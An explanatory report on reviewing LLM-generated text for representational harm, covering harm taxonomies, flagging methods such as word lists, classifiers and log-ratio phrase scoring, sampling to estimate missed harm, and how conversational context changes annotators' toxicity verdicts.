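# Expert and community review of flagged text for representational harm

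## What representational harm is and why people are asked to judge it

Representational harm is the harm that text, images or software do to a social group by stereotyping it, demeaning it or leaving it out. The term entered research on fairness in computing around 2017, and much of the recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs produce more text than anyone could read, so researchers use software to flag passages, usually one to a few sentences long, that may do this kind of harm. A person still has to read each flagged passage and decide whether it is harmful. Anyone who does this is called a reviewer here, whatever their background.

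A system does representational harm when it portrays some social groups less favourably than others, degrades them or ignores the fact that they exist. This is the most widely repeated definition, and it comes from a 2020 survey of research on bias in language technology by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) adopts it.

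Researchers usually contrast representational harm with allocative harm, in which people lose something material, such as a job, a loan or a medicine. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) describe a case where the first may occur without the second. An algorithm rates an applicant as a credit risk, but the applicant gets the loan anyway. The applicant has lost nothing material, but may have suffered a representational harm if the rating is wrong and leads them to think worse of themselves. Refused loans and lost wages are easier to count than lowered self-regard, which Chien and Danks suspect is why researchers long paid more attention to allocative harm.

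*Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier account of the interviews that Harvey and colleagues later published at length, gives a simple example of each of the three types. An LLM stereotypes when it calls a woman in healthcare a "nurse" and a man a "doctor" in otherwise identical contexts. It demeans when it produces a slur. It erases when a user asks for talented soccer players and it lists only men. Only the slur is objectionable when read by itself. The word "nurse" seems ordinary until one reads the matching sentence about the man, and every player on the list may deserve to be there.

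### What an utterance does to a group

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) starts from this gap between the words and the harm. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in 1962, treats speaking as a way of doing things and separates three aspects of any utterance. In "Can you pass the salt?", the locution is the words and their order. The illocution is the act the speaker performs with them, here a request. The perlocution is whatever happens in the world as a result, such as somebody passing the salt. The speaker could have made the same request with different words, such as "This food needs salt!"

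Corvi and colleagues apply speech act theory to the output of LLMs. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts (illocutions), and the harm as an effect of those acts (a perlocution). The effect is that the output helps entrench a harmful social hierarchy, which gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. They define each act by the likeness or difference it asserts.

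- A stereotyping act presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and it treats some trait as a mark of genuine membership. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine". The trait may be flattering, neutral or unflattering.
- A demeaning act also sets a group apart, and it takes power from the group, but it implies nothing about who counts as a real member: "Obviously bisexuals are messed up".
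- An erasing act denies differences that matter socially. "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" makes the range of human sexualities look simpler than it is.

These three types include 36 narrower patterns (four of stereotyping, 20 of demeaning and 12 of erasing), which Corvi and colleagues sort into categories by what they do to the people concerned. The table gives one pattern from each category, with X in place of a social group's name.

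| Type of act | What it does to the group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Fixes a trait on all members | "All X are [characteristic]" |
| Demeaning | Stigmatises | "Being X is a sin" |
| Demeaning | Sets apart as alien | "X are just really different from the rest of us" |
| Demeaning | Reduces to one feature | "X are so brave in the face of so much adversity" |
| Demeaning | Dehumanises | "X are such babies" |
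| Erasing | Treats unequal needs as equal | "No exceptions for X!" |
| Erasing | Merges the group with others or denies it | "There's no such thing as X" |

Sentences with no content words in common can do the same harm. Corvi and colleagues group together "X are such babies", "Why are X always whining?" and "X need to be disciplined". All three treat adults as children, and a list of forbidden words would probably miss all of them.

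Praise is harder to classify under this scheme. For *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026) had an LLM write stories about disabled people, including one whose heroine, Ana, becomes an inspiration to many. Corvi and colleagues list this sort of glorifying as a pattern of demeaning. But in a note on stereotyping, they mention "inspiration porn", a critical name for stories that use disabled people to uplift everyone else, as a way to stereotype through glorification. Two reviewers who agree that such a passage is harmful could therefore assign it to different types of harm, both citing Corvi and colleagues.

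Chien and Danks have a more basic objection to most definitions of representational harm. In the literature they surveyed, every type of harm except denying people the chance to identify themselves was defined by observable behaviour, either of individuals or of society as a whole. These definitions, which they call behaviourist, assume that people who see a negative association come to accept it, and so leave out the reader's own reasoning and experience. The definitions also exclude harm that never shows in behaviour. Chien and Danks want to include changes in what people believe and feel about a group, including their own, that may eventually injure someone.

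Chien and Danks worked from a real conversation in which ChatGPT, asked for famous soccer stars, named only men. A girl who reads the list may conclude that she can't get recognition or fair pay in soccer, and drop the sport from her plans. Another reader may come to see soccer as a game for men. These effects can occur even though nobody has insulted or excluded anyone. Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of them, such as regret over decisions and social anxiety, but Chien and Danks doubt that a company could survey its users after every exchange without annoying them and biasing the answers.

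Corvi and colleagues reply that the two accounts complement each other because theirs classifies acts and Chien and Danks's classifies effects. That seems right, but while a reviewer can often tell from a passage what act it performs, the passage doesn't show what its readers went on to believe. Corvi and colleagues concede this for one effect on an earlier list, people's reduced ability to take part in public debate, which they think calls for studies of human behaviour over time. A reviewer who marks a passage as harmful is therefore partly predicting how it affects people the reviewer has never met.

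### Why a statistical difference is not yet a harm

If harm often lies in a pattern rather than in any single word, counting can help find it. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) had 23 LLMs write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as age or religion, and left the others open. The study found 1,580 pairings in which another trait appeared with the fixed one significantly more often than chance would predict, and at least twice as often. For example, older characters tend to be retired, and Jewish characters tend to work in business, finance or law. Both pairings pass the same statistical test, and the counts don't show that the second is worse than the first.

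To tell them apart, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 residents of the United Kingdom, and about eight of them rated each pairing from 1 to 5 on whether it reinforces a harmful stereotype. The researchers counted a pairing as harmful if its median rating was 4 or more, and about 15 per cent of pairings met that threshold. The link from "Jewish" to the financial professions had a median of 4 and a mean of 3.86. The link from "senior" to "retired" was rated benign, but the raters' instructions had used it as an example of a generally benign pairing. A clearer benign case is the link from "child" to "student", which all 23 models produced and which had a mean of 1.12.

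The pairings rated as harmful include some that most raters think are real. Le Jeune and colleagues asked separately whether each pattern is frequent in real life, and most raters thought that the link between Jewish people and finance is not. The link from low income to basic education had the same mean harm rating, 3.86, even though most raters thought that pattern was real.

The finance link stands out because of its history. *A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) lists stereotypes about Jewish people that developers should test language models for. The list includes the "seemingly benign" idea that Jewish people are financially successful, along with the myths that they are greedy and dishonest. A reader who knows these old accusations can recognise them in the compliment, but a table of how often two traits occur together does not record that history.

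Some differences in wording follow from what defines the group. Words such as "cane" and "sign language" will be more common in stories about disabled people, so Desimone and Alonso Alemany remove such terms before anyone looks for bias. They use statistics to find the remaining differences and leave the question of harm to experts. Chien and Danks argue that even a negative association may be permissible. A system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the economy correctly, and deleting the association could lead people to receive loans without the support they need. Le Jeune and colleagues' raters might have disagreed, since they judged the link between poverty and low education harmful.

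People also disagree about whether trivial associations are harmful. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024) asked respondents about objects that many people associate with men or with women, and their answers varied widely. One respondent saw no harm in linking ties with men, calling it "just a fashion choice". Another objected to linking handbags with women because it implies that women care more about their looks.

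A panel's verdict is also a measurement, and it can be wrong. Le Jeune and colleagues' raters gave the link from "urban" to "childless" a mean of 4.29, well above the mean for the link between Jewish people and finance, and they gave the link from "child" to "homeless" only 1.57. Both numbers are hard to defend, and with about eight raters for each pairing, a few odd ratings can shift the mean. Human judgement is still needed because the counts do not settle the matter.

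### Three steps of measurement, and where reviewers enter

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to one social scientists have had for decades with abstract concepts whose meanings are disputed, such as democracy and ideology. It adapts a framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) sets out the framework in three steps. The first is to define the concept precisely. The second is to build an instrument, which may be a classifier, a set of guidelines for reviewers or a scoring rule. The third is to apply it to a body of text. Throughout all three steps, evaluators also check whether the results mean what they are supposed to mean.

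Suppose the aim is to measure how far a system's output demeans women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. In the first step the researchers list the patterns that count, such as equating a group with animals or with a disease, and state how the patterns combine. In Wallach and colleagues' example they simply add up:

D = n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ

Here nᵢ is the number of times pattern i occurs in an output, and D is the output's score. An output that twice equates a group with animals and once with a disease scores 3. The rule gives every pattern the same weight, so one slur counts as much as one patronising remark. That may be a poor choice, but it is written into the definition, so people who know nothing about software can see it and argue with it.

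Wallach and colleagues want members of the groups concerned to critique the definition of the harm at the first step. In their example, people with experience of the harm might point out that the list of patterns omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational". In some projects, community members write the definition themselves. At the second step, the researchers must decide whom to ask. Sociolinguists are practised at spotting linguistic patterns, members of the groups know the experience, and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) probably cost least but may need more training. Pilot reviewers then show where the guidelines are ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues add that affected people can check an instrument's results for false alarms and misses. At the third step, reviewers apply the guidelines to passages one after another, which is what most people would think of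 as the review.

Many projects build a measurement instrument without first defining precisely what it should measure. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used collections of test sentences about stereotypes, which offer only a broad definition. The crowdworkers for both collections had to rely on their own idea of a stereotype, including whether a true generalisation can be one.

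Nguyen and colleagues tried out the first step on Corvi and colleagues' definition of erasure. In six workshops in New York, 23 people proposed their own definitions, labelled examples and then read the official version. They largely agreed with it, but Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people who are shown a finished definition tend to say it looks reasonable, so this is weaker support than it sounds. The disagreements are more informative. The taxonomy lists "No X allowed" as erasure, but the participants did not think a women-only event erased anyone. They did see erasure when the announcement also told trans women to make their own spaces.

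Participants also described a harm that appears only across many passages. In one scenario, a system kept writing love stories about a man and a woman, and a participant said it would be erasure if the system still did so after a hundred requests. Corvi and colleagues' scheme deals with individual utterances, and a reviewer who reads only one of these stories has nothing to object to.

### What practitioners wanted from an instrument

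Researchers have published many instruments for measuring representational harm, from toxicity classifiers to collections of test sentences. Between June and August 2024, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose work included evaluating LLM-based systems for such harm, half of them at large technology companies. No public instrument had more than two users in the group, and every interviewee described at least one public instrument they had considered and rejected.

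The interviewees' first concern was validity, meaning whether an instrument measures what people think it measures. Several complained that the concept being measured had no clear definition. One found that many samples in a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate-speech detection merely contained words about gender. Another said that every public benchmark they used had a few rows that made no sense, which led them to doubt the rest. Half of the interviewees also worried that an LLM might have seen public test data in training.

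The second concern was specificity, or how well a test fit their own system. People can learn little about a workplace assistant from a test built on casual chat, and a general dataset of racial stereotypes may contain none of those that a particular product would produce. In the earlier account of the interviews, nine of the 12 interviewees felt that measuring representational harms takes more, and different, information than measuring harms such as privacy violations, and six said they needed context. They also described ordinary obstacles. Some companies had promised not to send customers' data to outside tools, some datasets had the wrong licence, and some teams had no time to search for what already existed.

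Reliability, meaning that an instrument gives similar results when people use it in similar ways, played almost no part in these decisions. The interviewees thought it desirable, but none reported rejecting an instrument for lack of it, even though other researchers have documented that many of these instruments are unreliable. Harvey and colleagues suspect that most instruments failed before reliability came up, because practitioners first checked validity and specificity, then whether they could understand the results and act on them.

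The interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Harvey and colleagues got one interview from 73 unsolicited emails, and they think people who had run into trouble were probably more willing to talk. Still, the order of the checks also makes sense for human review. If reviewers work from a list of demeaning patterns that omits "inspirational", they may agree on every passage about a disabled character and all miss the same harm.

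## Selecting the passages for review

Reviewers can also miss a harm because they never see the passage that contains it. A team with thousands of passages to choose from relies on flags, which may come from a word list, a toxicity classifier, a reader's complaint or a comparison between social groups. Each source finds some kinds of harm far more easily than others, and careful reviewing cannot catch a harm in a passage that no source flagged.

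### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

The simplest way to flag text is with a word list. Software marks every passage that contains a listed term, and anyone can read the list to see why a passage was marked. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) tests a filter built from the ten words that best predicted whether a comment on a news site was toxic (roughly, rude or abusive). The filter removed 57,000 of 1.7 million comments that people had already labelled, and 58 per cent of those removed were toxic. It found only a third of the roughly 100,000 toxic comments in the collection.

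The first figure is precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and the second is recall, the share of harmful items that the filter flagged. Accuracy, the share of all comments that the filter classified correctly, was high, at nearly 95 per cent, because most comments were harmless and the filter did not flag most of those.

Word lists can also miss flattering stereotypes. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They counted words from published lists of traits that Americans stereotypically attach to Black and to White people. The models used only neutral or positive-sounding words from the list for Black people, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "criminal" or "lazy". GPT-3.5 used words from that list more often for White people than for Black people. Yet GPT-4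 wrote about a Black woman with "unspoken strength and resilience" whose hair is a crown passed down by "generations of strong Black women". Cheng and colleagues argue that if such phrases dominate descriptions of Black people and are absent from those of White people, they feed a one-dimensional story that the list fails to capture.

Keywords also shape the datasets researchers use to build their tools. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared three datasets of abusive posts and found that the more a dataset relied on keywords, the less abuse it contained relative to merely offensive language. *ConvAbuse* (2021) partly addresses this problem in its dataset of abuse aimed at conversational software. The paper grouped conversations by the share of sentences containing listed terms, from none to a quarter, and sampled from every group, so people also labelled text from conversations with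 no listed terms.

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can flag a hostile passage that contains no listed word. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, tested publicly available classifiers on 240,000 tweets sampled at random from a single day in September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet, and on average 0.7 per cent of tweets were hateful. Moderators who read the highest-scoring 1 per cent of tweets would have found only 20 to 40 per cent of the hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries studied. To find more than 80 per cent, they would have had to read at least 10 per cent of all tweets.

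In 10 of the 12 samples, attacks over politics were over-represented among the hate that the classifiers missed, and attacks over gender were over-represented in 7. Tweets on which the three labellers had disagreed were also over-represented. A team that reviews only flagged text will therefore see too many clear cases, and its members will probably agree with each other more than they would on the full range of harmful text.

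Tonneau and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data. Classifiers did better where the groups covered by academic datasets matched the groups that people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of data made no significant difference. Disability was one of the rare targets in their sample, so the study provides little evidence of how well the classifiers protect disabled people.

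These tools detect hostility, and a patronising story may contain none. Cheng and colleagues used a sentiment analyser to score their generated descriptions from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The averages were 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4. A filter for negative language would pass nearly all of the descriptions.

Teams also depend on whoever runs the classifier. Perspective API, a free service that often performed best in Tonneau and colleagues' test, will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Teams that rely on it will need another tool, which may flag different passages.

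### Reports from readers

Readers can object to text that no list or classifier would flag, and a reader from the group concerned may recognise an insult that outsiders overlook. Large platforms routinely collect these objections as user reports. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes a "proactive rate", the share of the hateful content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. This rate leaves out hateful content that neither the company nor its users noticed.

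Many people who notice something harmful do not report it. Lisbon Council's *Children Aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content* presents a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which 47 per cent of children who encountered harmful content ignored it or scrolled past. The survey covers children and harmful content of every kind, so the rate for adults who read a stereotype may be quite different. Reports can also be wrong or malicious. Wei and colleagues point out that anyone can flag a post without a concrete reason.

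Chatbot text poses a further difficulty because a user who reads about a female "nurse" does not see the matching reply about a male "doctor" and so has no reason to complain.

### Comparing texts about different groups

Researchers can compare what a model writes about different groups. Cheng and colleagues had language models write 2,700 self-descriptions of imagined people of different races and genders. They then looked for words that were significantly more common for one group than for a default group (White people for race, men for gender), without using a list of stereotypes. These words included "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, and "strength" and "resilience" for Black women. Cheng and colleagues connect the praise for resilience to research that links the ideal of the Strong Black Woman with psychological distress and poor health.

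Someone still has to choose the default group in advance, and the wording of the prompt affects the result. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) repeated this kind of analysis with different ways of signalling the group. When the prompt used a name instead of an explicit label, or took the form of an interview, fewer of the descriptions contained stereotyped words. A study that uses "a Black woman" in every prompt may therefore find more stereotypes than a user who only mentions a name would see.

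A comparison also cancels out what the two sets of texts have in common. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), LLMs wrote social media posts in the voice of disabled people and of people in general. The posts for disabled people tended to move from a challenge through growth to acceptance, while the general posts mostly described a single day. A comparison would detect that difference. But both sets were unrealistically cheerful, and the researchers think this cheerfulness may do harm in stories about disability. A score based on the difference between the two sets would give the cheerfulness little weight.

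Omission is harder still because there may be no passage to flag. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) measured how much language models leave out minority groups when the prompt mentions no identity. To review omission, a team has to give reviewers a set of outputs or a table of counts.

### From paired prompts to a ranked list

Most group comparisons produce a list of words, or of paired traits as in StereoTales. Desimone and Alonso Alemany also use the comparison to choose whole passages for experts to read. They begin with pairs of prompts in Spanish. In one pair, the first prompt asks the language model Llama 3.3 70B for a story about Ana, a blind person who has a work meeting, and the second describes Ana as a person wearing glasses instead. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so differences that recur across many pairs probably come from the change in description.

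The next step is to count phrases. Exact phrases are often too rare to compare, so software reduces each content word to its lemma, or dictionary form, and groups phrases that have the same lemmas in any order. For example, "enfrentado obstáculos" ("faced obstacles") and "obstáculos que había enfrentado" ("obstacles that she had faced") are counted together. Grouping makes the counts larger and steadier, but it sometimes merges phrases with different meanings, such as "hacer del mundo", as in making the world a better place, and "mundo la hizo" ("world made her").

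Each phrase group w then receives a score:

BS(w) = log [ P(w | group) / P(w | control) ]

P(w | group) is the phrase group's share of all phrases in the stories about disabled characters, and P(w | control) is its share in the control stories. The score is zero when the phrase group is equally common in both, positive when it is more common in the disability stories, and negative when it is more common in the control stories.

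*On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of ratio and shows how to read it. If the score is a natural logarithm, raising e to the power of the score gives the ratio. In the paper's Wikipedia data, "nurse" scored 1.32, so it was about 3.7 times as likely to appear near words for women as near words for men.

They also give a margin of error, which depends mainly on the two counts a and b:

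standard error ≈ √(1/a + 1/b)

Suppose a phrase group occurs 48 times in the disability stories and 10 times in an equally large set of control stories. Its score is log 4.8, or 1.57, with a standard error of 0.35. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.89 to 2.25, so the phrase group could be from 2.4 to 9.5 times as common in the disability stories.

Desimone and Alonso Alemany handle noise with cut-offs instead. A phrase group with one content word must occur at least 40 times, and the minimum falls to 20, 15 and 10 for groups with two, three and four content words. They also drop any score between −0.5 and 0.5, because 0.5 is roughly the standard deviation of the scores they got after splitting the stories at random. If random scores follow a bell curve, nearly a third of them lie more than one standard deviation from zero, so this test is lenient. The cut-off of 1.96 standard errors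 that Cheng and colleagues used lets through about 5 per cent.

Removing terms intrinsic to the group, such as "cane", also has a drawback, because the method discards every phrase group that contains one. If "blindness" is on the list of these terms, a phrase such as "despite her blindness" adds nothing to a passage's score, although a reviewer might well object to it.

The last step uses the scored phrases to select passages. A candidate passage is three consecutive sentences from a disability story, and the middle sentence must contain a disability term. Its score is the sum of its phrases' scores, excluding any phrase wholly contained in a longer one. Software ranks the candidates by score, and the experts start with the highest. Because the score isn't divided by the number of words, long sentences have an advantage. A passage in which colleagues talk down to Ana without mentioning her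 disability can't enter the ranking.

### How the passage about Ana reached the top

Desimone and Alonso Alemany give an example of a high-scoring passage from the end of a story. In the first sentence, Ana has shown that with determination and the right support, anyone can overcome obstacles and reach their goals. In the second, her story "became an inspiration" to many, and it shows that disability is not a limit to success but part of the human diversity that enriches communities. In the third, Ana has graduated and continues on her path to success, working on innovative projects and helping to make the world more inclusive and accessible.

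Thirteen phrase groups contribute to the score. The table gives the wording from this passage, translated from Spanish.

| Phrase in the passage | Score |
|---|---|
| "determination and the right" | 4.42 |
| "barriers that [they] may" | 4.42 |
| "inclusive and accessible" | 4.42 |
| "right support" | 4.42 |
| "anyone can overcome" | 3.38 |
| "became an inspiration" | 1.57 |
| "obstacles and reach" | 1.13 |
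| "may meet" | 1.05 |
| "story became" | 1.03 |
| "reach their goals" | 1.00 |
| "but a part" | 0.96 |
| "the world a place" | 0.89 |
| "make the world" | 0.74 |

The scores add up to about 29.4, and the four phrase groups that score 4.42 account for 60 per cent of that. Four different groups are unlikely to have the same ratio by chance. The shared score probably comes from a rule for phrases that never occur in the control stories. For these the formula divides by zero and the score is infinite, so Desimone and Alonso Alemany replace it with the largest finite score in the analysis. They don't mark which scores they replaced, but 4.42 is almost certainly that maximum. One of the four groups may have set it, so at least three of them probably never appear in the control stories.

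The ceiling changes which phrases count most. With natural logarithms, a finite score of 4.42 means a phrase group is about 83 times as common in the disability stories. A group that occurs 20 times there and never in the control stories gets the same score on much weaker evidence. If the two sets of stories are equally large and each occurrence is independent, a count of 20 to 0 is compatible with a true ratio of only five to one, which would score about 1.6, close to the score for "became an inspiration".

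Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, had the same problem when they compared how Democrats and Republicans spoke about abortion in the United States Senate. When they kept infinite scores, words that only one party had used filled the top of the lists, with "bankruptcy" among the most Democratic words and "industry" among the most Republican. Setting a minimum frequency doesn't fix this, because the most extreme scores then come from words that barely reach the minimum. Monroe and colleagues got better results by dividing each score by its standard error, which gives a z-score. The top words then reflected the dispute, with Republicans talking about babies and Democrats about women and their right to choose.

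Invented counts for three phrase groups in two equally large sets of stories illustrate the difference. The z-scores use counts with 0.5 added to each to avoid dividing by zero.

| Disability stories | Control stories | Score with a ceiling of 4.42 | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4.42 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 3.91 | 12.4 |
| 48 | 10 | 1.57 | 4.5 |

The phrase group that comes first under the ceiling rule comes last by z-score.

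Overlapping phrases inflate the total further. "Determination and the right" and "right support" share a word in the Spanish, but both count because neither contains the other. Together they add 8.84 points for one stock phrase, "determination and the right support".

Desimone and Alonso Alemany point to "anyone can overcome", "became an inspiration" and "reach their goals" as reasons the passage may be a problem. These phrases account for only a fifth of the score. Most of the rest comes from language about support, barriers and access, much of which many disabled people would welcome. The method found a passage worth debating, but largely because of phrases that nobody has called harmful.

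No one outside the project has confirmed that the passage is harmful. The paper reports no expert panel, and Desimone and Alonso Alemany themselves read the passage as possible inspiration porn. They also describe their method as less costly than assessments that require immersion in a particular setting. That is plausible, since experts would read only a short list, but the paper doesn't measure the experts' time or the harm they would miss.

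Their example from the other end of the ranking suggests that a team that reads only from the top of the list could miss harm. Juan, who uses a wheelchair, stops to enjoy the scenery in a park and then moves easily along the path. He passes families with children, couples holding hands and friends who share laughs and conversation. The passage scores below zero because "shared laughs" and "enjoy the scenery" are more typical of the control stories. But the people Juan passes are the ones laughing, and he is alone in these three sentences. Some reviewers would see an ordinary day out, and others might see a disabled man left out of the social life around him.

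### Sampling the text that nobody flagged

To find out what a flag misses, reviewers have to read some of the text that it passed over. Suppose a system has produced 10,000 passages. The software flags 200, and reviewers judge 120 of these harmful, so precision is 60 per cent. The reviewers then read 300 passages drawn at random from the 9,800 without a flag and judge six of them harmful. If that rate holds for all the unflagged text, then:

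missed passages ≈ 9,800 × 6/300 = 196

recall ≈ 120 / (120 + 196) = 38 per cent

The flag found fewer than two in five of the harmful passages. Its accuracy would still be about 97 per cent, but flagging nothing would be almost as accurate, because an estimated 9,684 of the 10,000 passages are harmless.

Six is a small number, so the estimate is rough. The exact 95 per cent interval for six out of 300 is 0.74 to 4.3 per cent. Wei and colleagues calculate a range for recall by putting the two ends of such an interval into the recall formula. Here, the flag could have missed from about 72 to 421 passages, which would put recall between 62 and 22 per cent. The team can say with some confidence that the flag misses a substantial amount of harm, but not whether it finds most of the harm.

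Even if the reviewers had found no harmful passages in a sample of 300, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 per cent, which would mean nearly 100 missed passages.

Greater precision requires many more passages when harm is rare. Wei and colleagues calculate that, to estimate a rate to within a fifth of its true value with 95 per cent confidence, reviewers need about 1,500 random passages if 5.9 per cent are harmful, about 9,500 if 1 per cent are, and about 96,000 if 0.1 per cent are. For the 2 per cent rate in the example, their formula gives about 4,700. About 3,200 would be enough because there are only 9,800 unflagged passages in total, but that is still more than ten times the original sample.

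Stratified sampling can reduce the work. A classifier sorts the unflagged text into bands by score, reviewers read a random sample from each band, and the team weights each band's result by the band's share of the text:

estimated rate = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

N_h is the number of passages in band h, N is the total number of unflagged passages, and p_h is the share of band h's sample that reviewers judge harmful. Reviewers can read fewer passages overall by reading more where the verdicts are mixed and less where nearly every passage is harmless. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best version halved the number of comments that people had to label. A poor classifier makes the sampling less efficient but does not bias the result, because people still make the judgements. For a ranking like Desimone and Alonso Alemany's, the bands could run from the top of the list to the bottom, so that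 reviewers would read some passages like Juan's.

Wei and colleagues also tried this on six Reddit forums, estimating the share of personal attacks that moderators had removed. The estimates ranged from about 10 per cent on the politics forum to 84 per cent on the legal advice forum. These are upper limits, because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack. That assumption probably inflates the figure for the legal advice forum, where moderators also remove many comments for being off topic.

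Some companies now want to automate part of this measurement. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was using AI to help measure how much content breaks its rules. Wei and colleagues warn that an estimate based on classifiers alone will be biased, because classifiers make mistakes. The danger is greatest when the software used to measure the misses overlooks the same kinds of content as the software being checked.

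Human reviewers make mistakes too, and random sampling magnifies the effect of those mistakes on the estimates. In the example, each of the 300 sampled passages represents about 33 passages. If two of the six passages judged harmful are actually harmless, the estimate of missed passages falls from 196 to 131, and estimated recall rises from 38 to 48 per cent. If reviewers mislabel one in a hundred harmless passages as harmful, about three of the six judgements would be errors.

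## Deciding what reviewers see: surrounding text and level of abstraction

Before a review starts, the team has to make two decisions that affect the verdicts. The first is how much context to provide, meaning the text and facts around a passage. Even careful reviewers can misjudge a passage if they haven't seen a sentence that would change their minds. The second is the level of abstraction, which is whether reviewers judge a word, a passage, a matched pair of texts, or a general pattern across thousands of texts.

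### The same comments with and without context

The clearest experiments concern toxic comments online, where the context is the earlier part of the conversation. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, took 250 random comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group of crowdworkers saw only the comment, while a separate group also saw the discussion's title and the preceding comment, called the parent. Three people in each group judged every comment. With context, nine comments (3.6 per cent) went from being judged non-toxic to toxic, and four (1.6 per cent) went the other way. The reply "Great argument!" shows how context can matter, since it looks like praise until one reads the parent, which tells another editor "you're inherently stupid".

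A split of nine to four is only weak evidence that context raises toxicity judgments more often than it lowers them. If both were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 27 per cent of the time. A larger sample also suggests that context raises toxicity judgments. People who saw the parent comment judged 1.5 per cent of 10,000 comments toxic, while people who saw no context judged 0.6 per cent of 10,000 other comments toxic.

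The task's design may explain part of the rise. In pilot tests, crowdworkers who saw more of the thread tended to ignore all of it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues therefore showed only the parent comment and the title, and asked whether the parent was less, more or equally toxic. That question makes people read the parent, but it may also make them more alert to rudeness.

On Twitter, context had the opposite effect, making annotators less likely to call a tweet abusive. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowdworkers label 8,018 tweets after reading the earlier tweets in each thread. About three months later, people from the same pool labelled the same tweets without context. The share labelled abusive was 10 per cent with context and 18 per cent without it. In one example, a user swears while announcing that they are hanging up. The previous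 tweet shows that they are playing along with a friend's joke about an angry phone call.

Swearing accounts for much of the difference. People who saw a tweet without context judged it much as a word list would, with a correlation of 0.77 between containing a profanity and receiving the label "abusive". With context, the correlation fell to 0.39.

Menini and colleagues also found that, with context, the share of tweets labelled abusive fell as threads got longer, from 12 per cent after one earlier tweet to 10 per cent after two to five and 6 per cent after six or more. This seemed to be partly because the tweets in long threads were milder to begin with, as the shares without context were 20, 18 and 14 per cent. But thread length does seem to matter, since context removed 42 per cent of the abusive labels in the shortest threads and 56 per cent in the longest.

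The largest of these experiments used 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, a public collection in which about ten people had already labelled each post without context. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, had five new people judge each post alongside the post it replied to. With context, the share of people who found the post toxic was lower for 24.3 per cent of posts, higher for 9.6 per cent and the same for the rest. When the researchers reduced each group's judgement to a yes or a no, 94.7 per cent of the verdicts were the same with and without context.

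Unequal panels probably exaggerate the falls in toxicity. Suppose each person has a 5 per cent chance of calling a certain kind of post toxic, whether or not they see the parent. At least one person will call the post toxic 40 per cent of the time in a panel of ten, but only 23 per cent of the time in a panel of five. Comparing the panels would show toxicity falling for 31 per cent of these posts and rising for 21 per cent, even though context had no effect. The yes-or-no result is safer to use, and it is close to the 5.2 per cent of verdicts that changed in the small Wikipedia sample.

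### Why context raises toxicity in one study and lowers it in another

Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, re-examined the Twitter data and found 1,070 tweets whose label changed. The number of abusive tweets fell by 672 overall, so 871 labels must have changed from abusive to harmless and 199 the other way. Comparing these figures with the Wikipedia results explains much of the apparent conflict.

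| Text | Verdict without context | Number | Changed with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Toxic | 11 | 4 (36%) |
| Wikipedia comments | Not toxic | 239 | 9 (3.8%) |
| Tweets | Abusive | 1,472 | 871 (59%) |
| Tweets | Not abusive | 6,546 | 199 (3.0%) |

In both samples, adding context changed the label of between 3 and 4 per cent of the harmless-looking comments to harmful. The samples differ mainly in how many comments looked harmful without context, 4 per cent on Wikipedia and 18 per cent on Twitter. If the Wikipedia rates had applied to the tweets, context would have removed roughly 535 abusive labels and added nearly 250, so the total would still have fallen. Wikipedia's 36 per cent removal rate comes from only 11 comments, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value.

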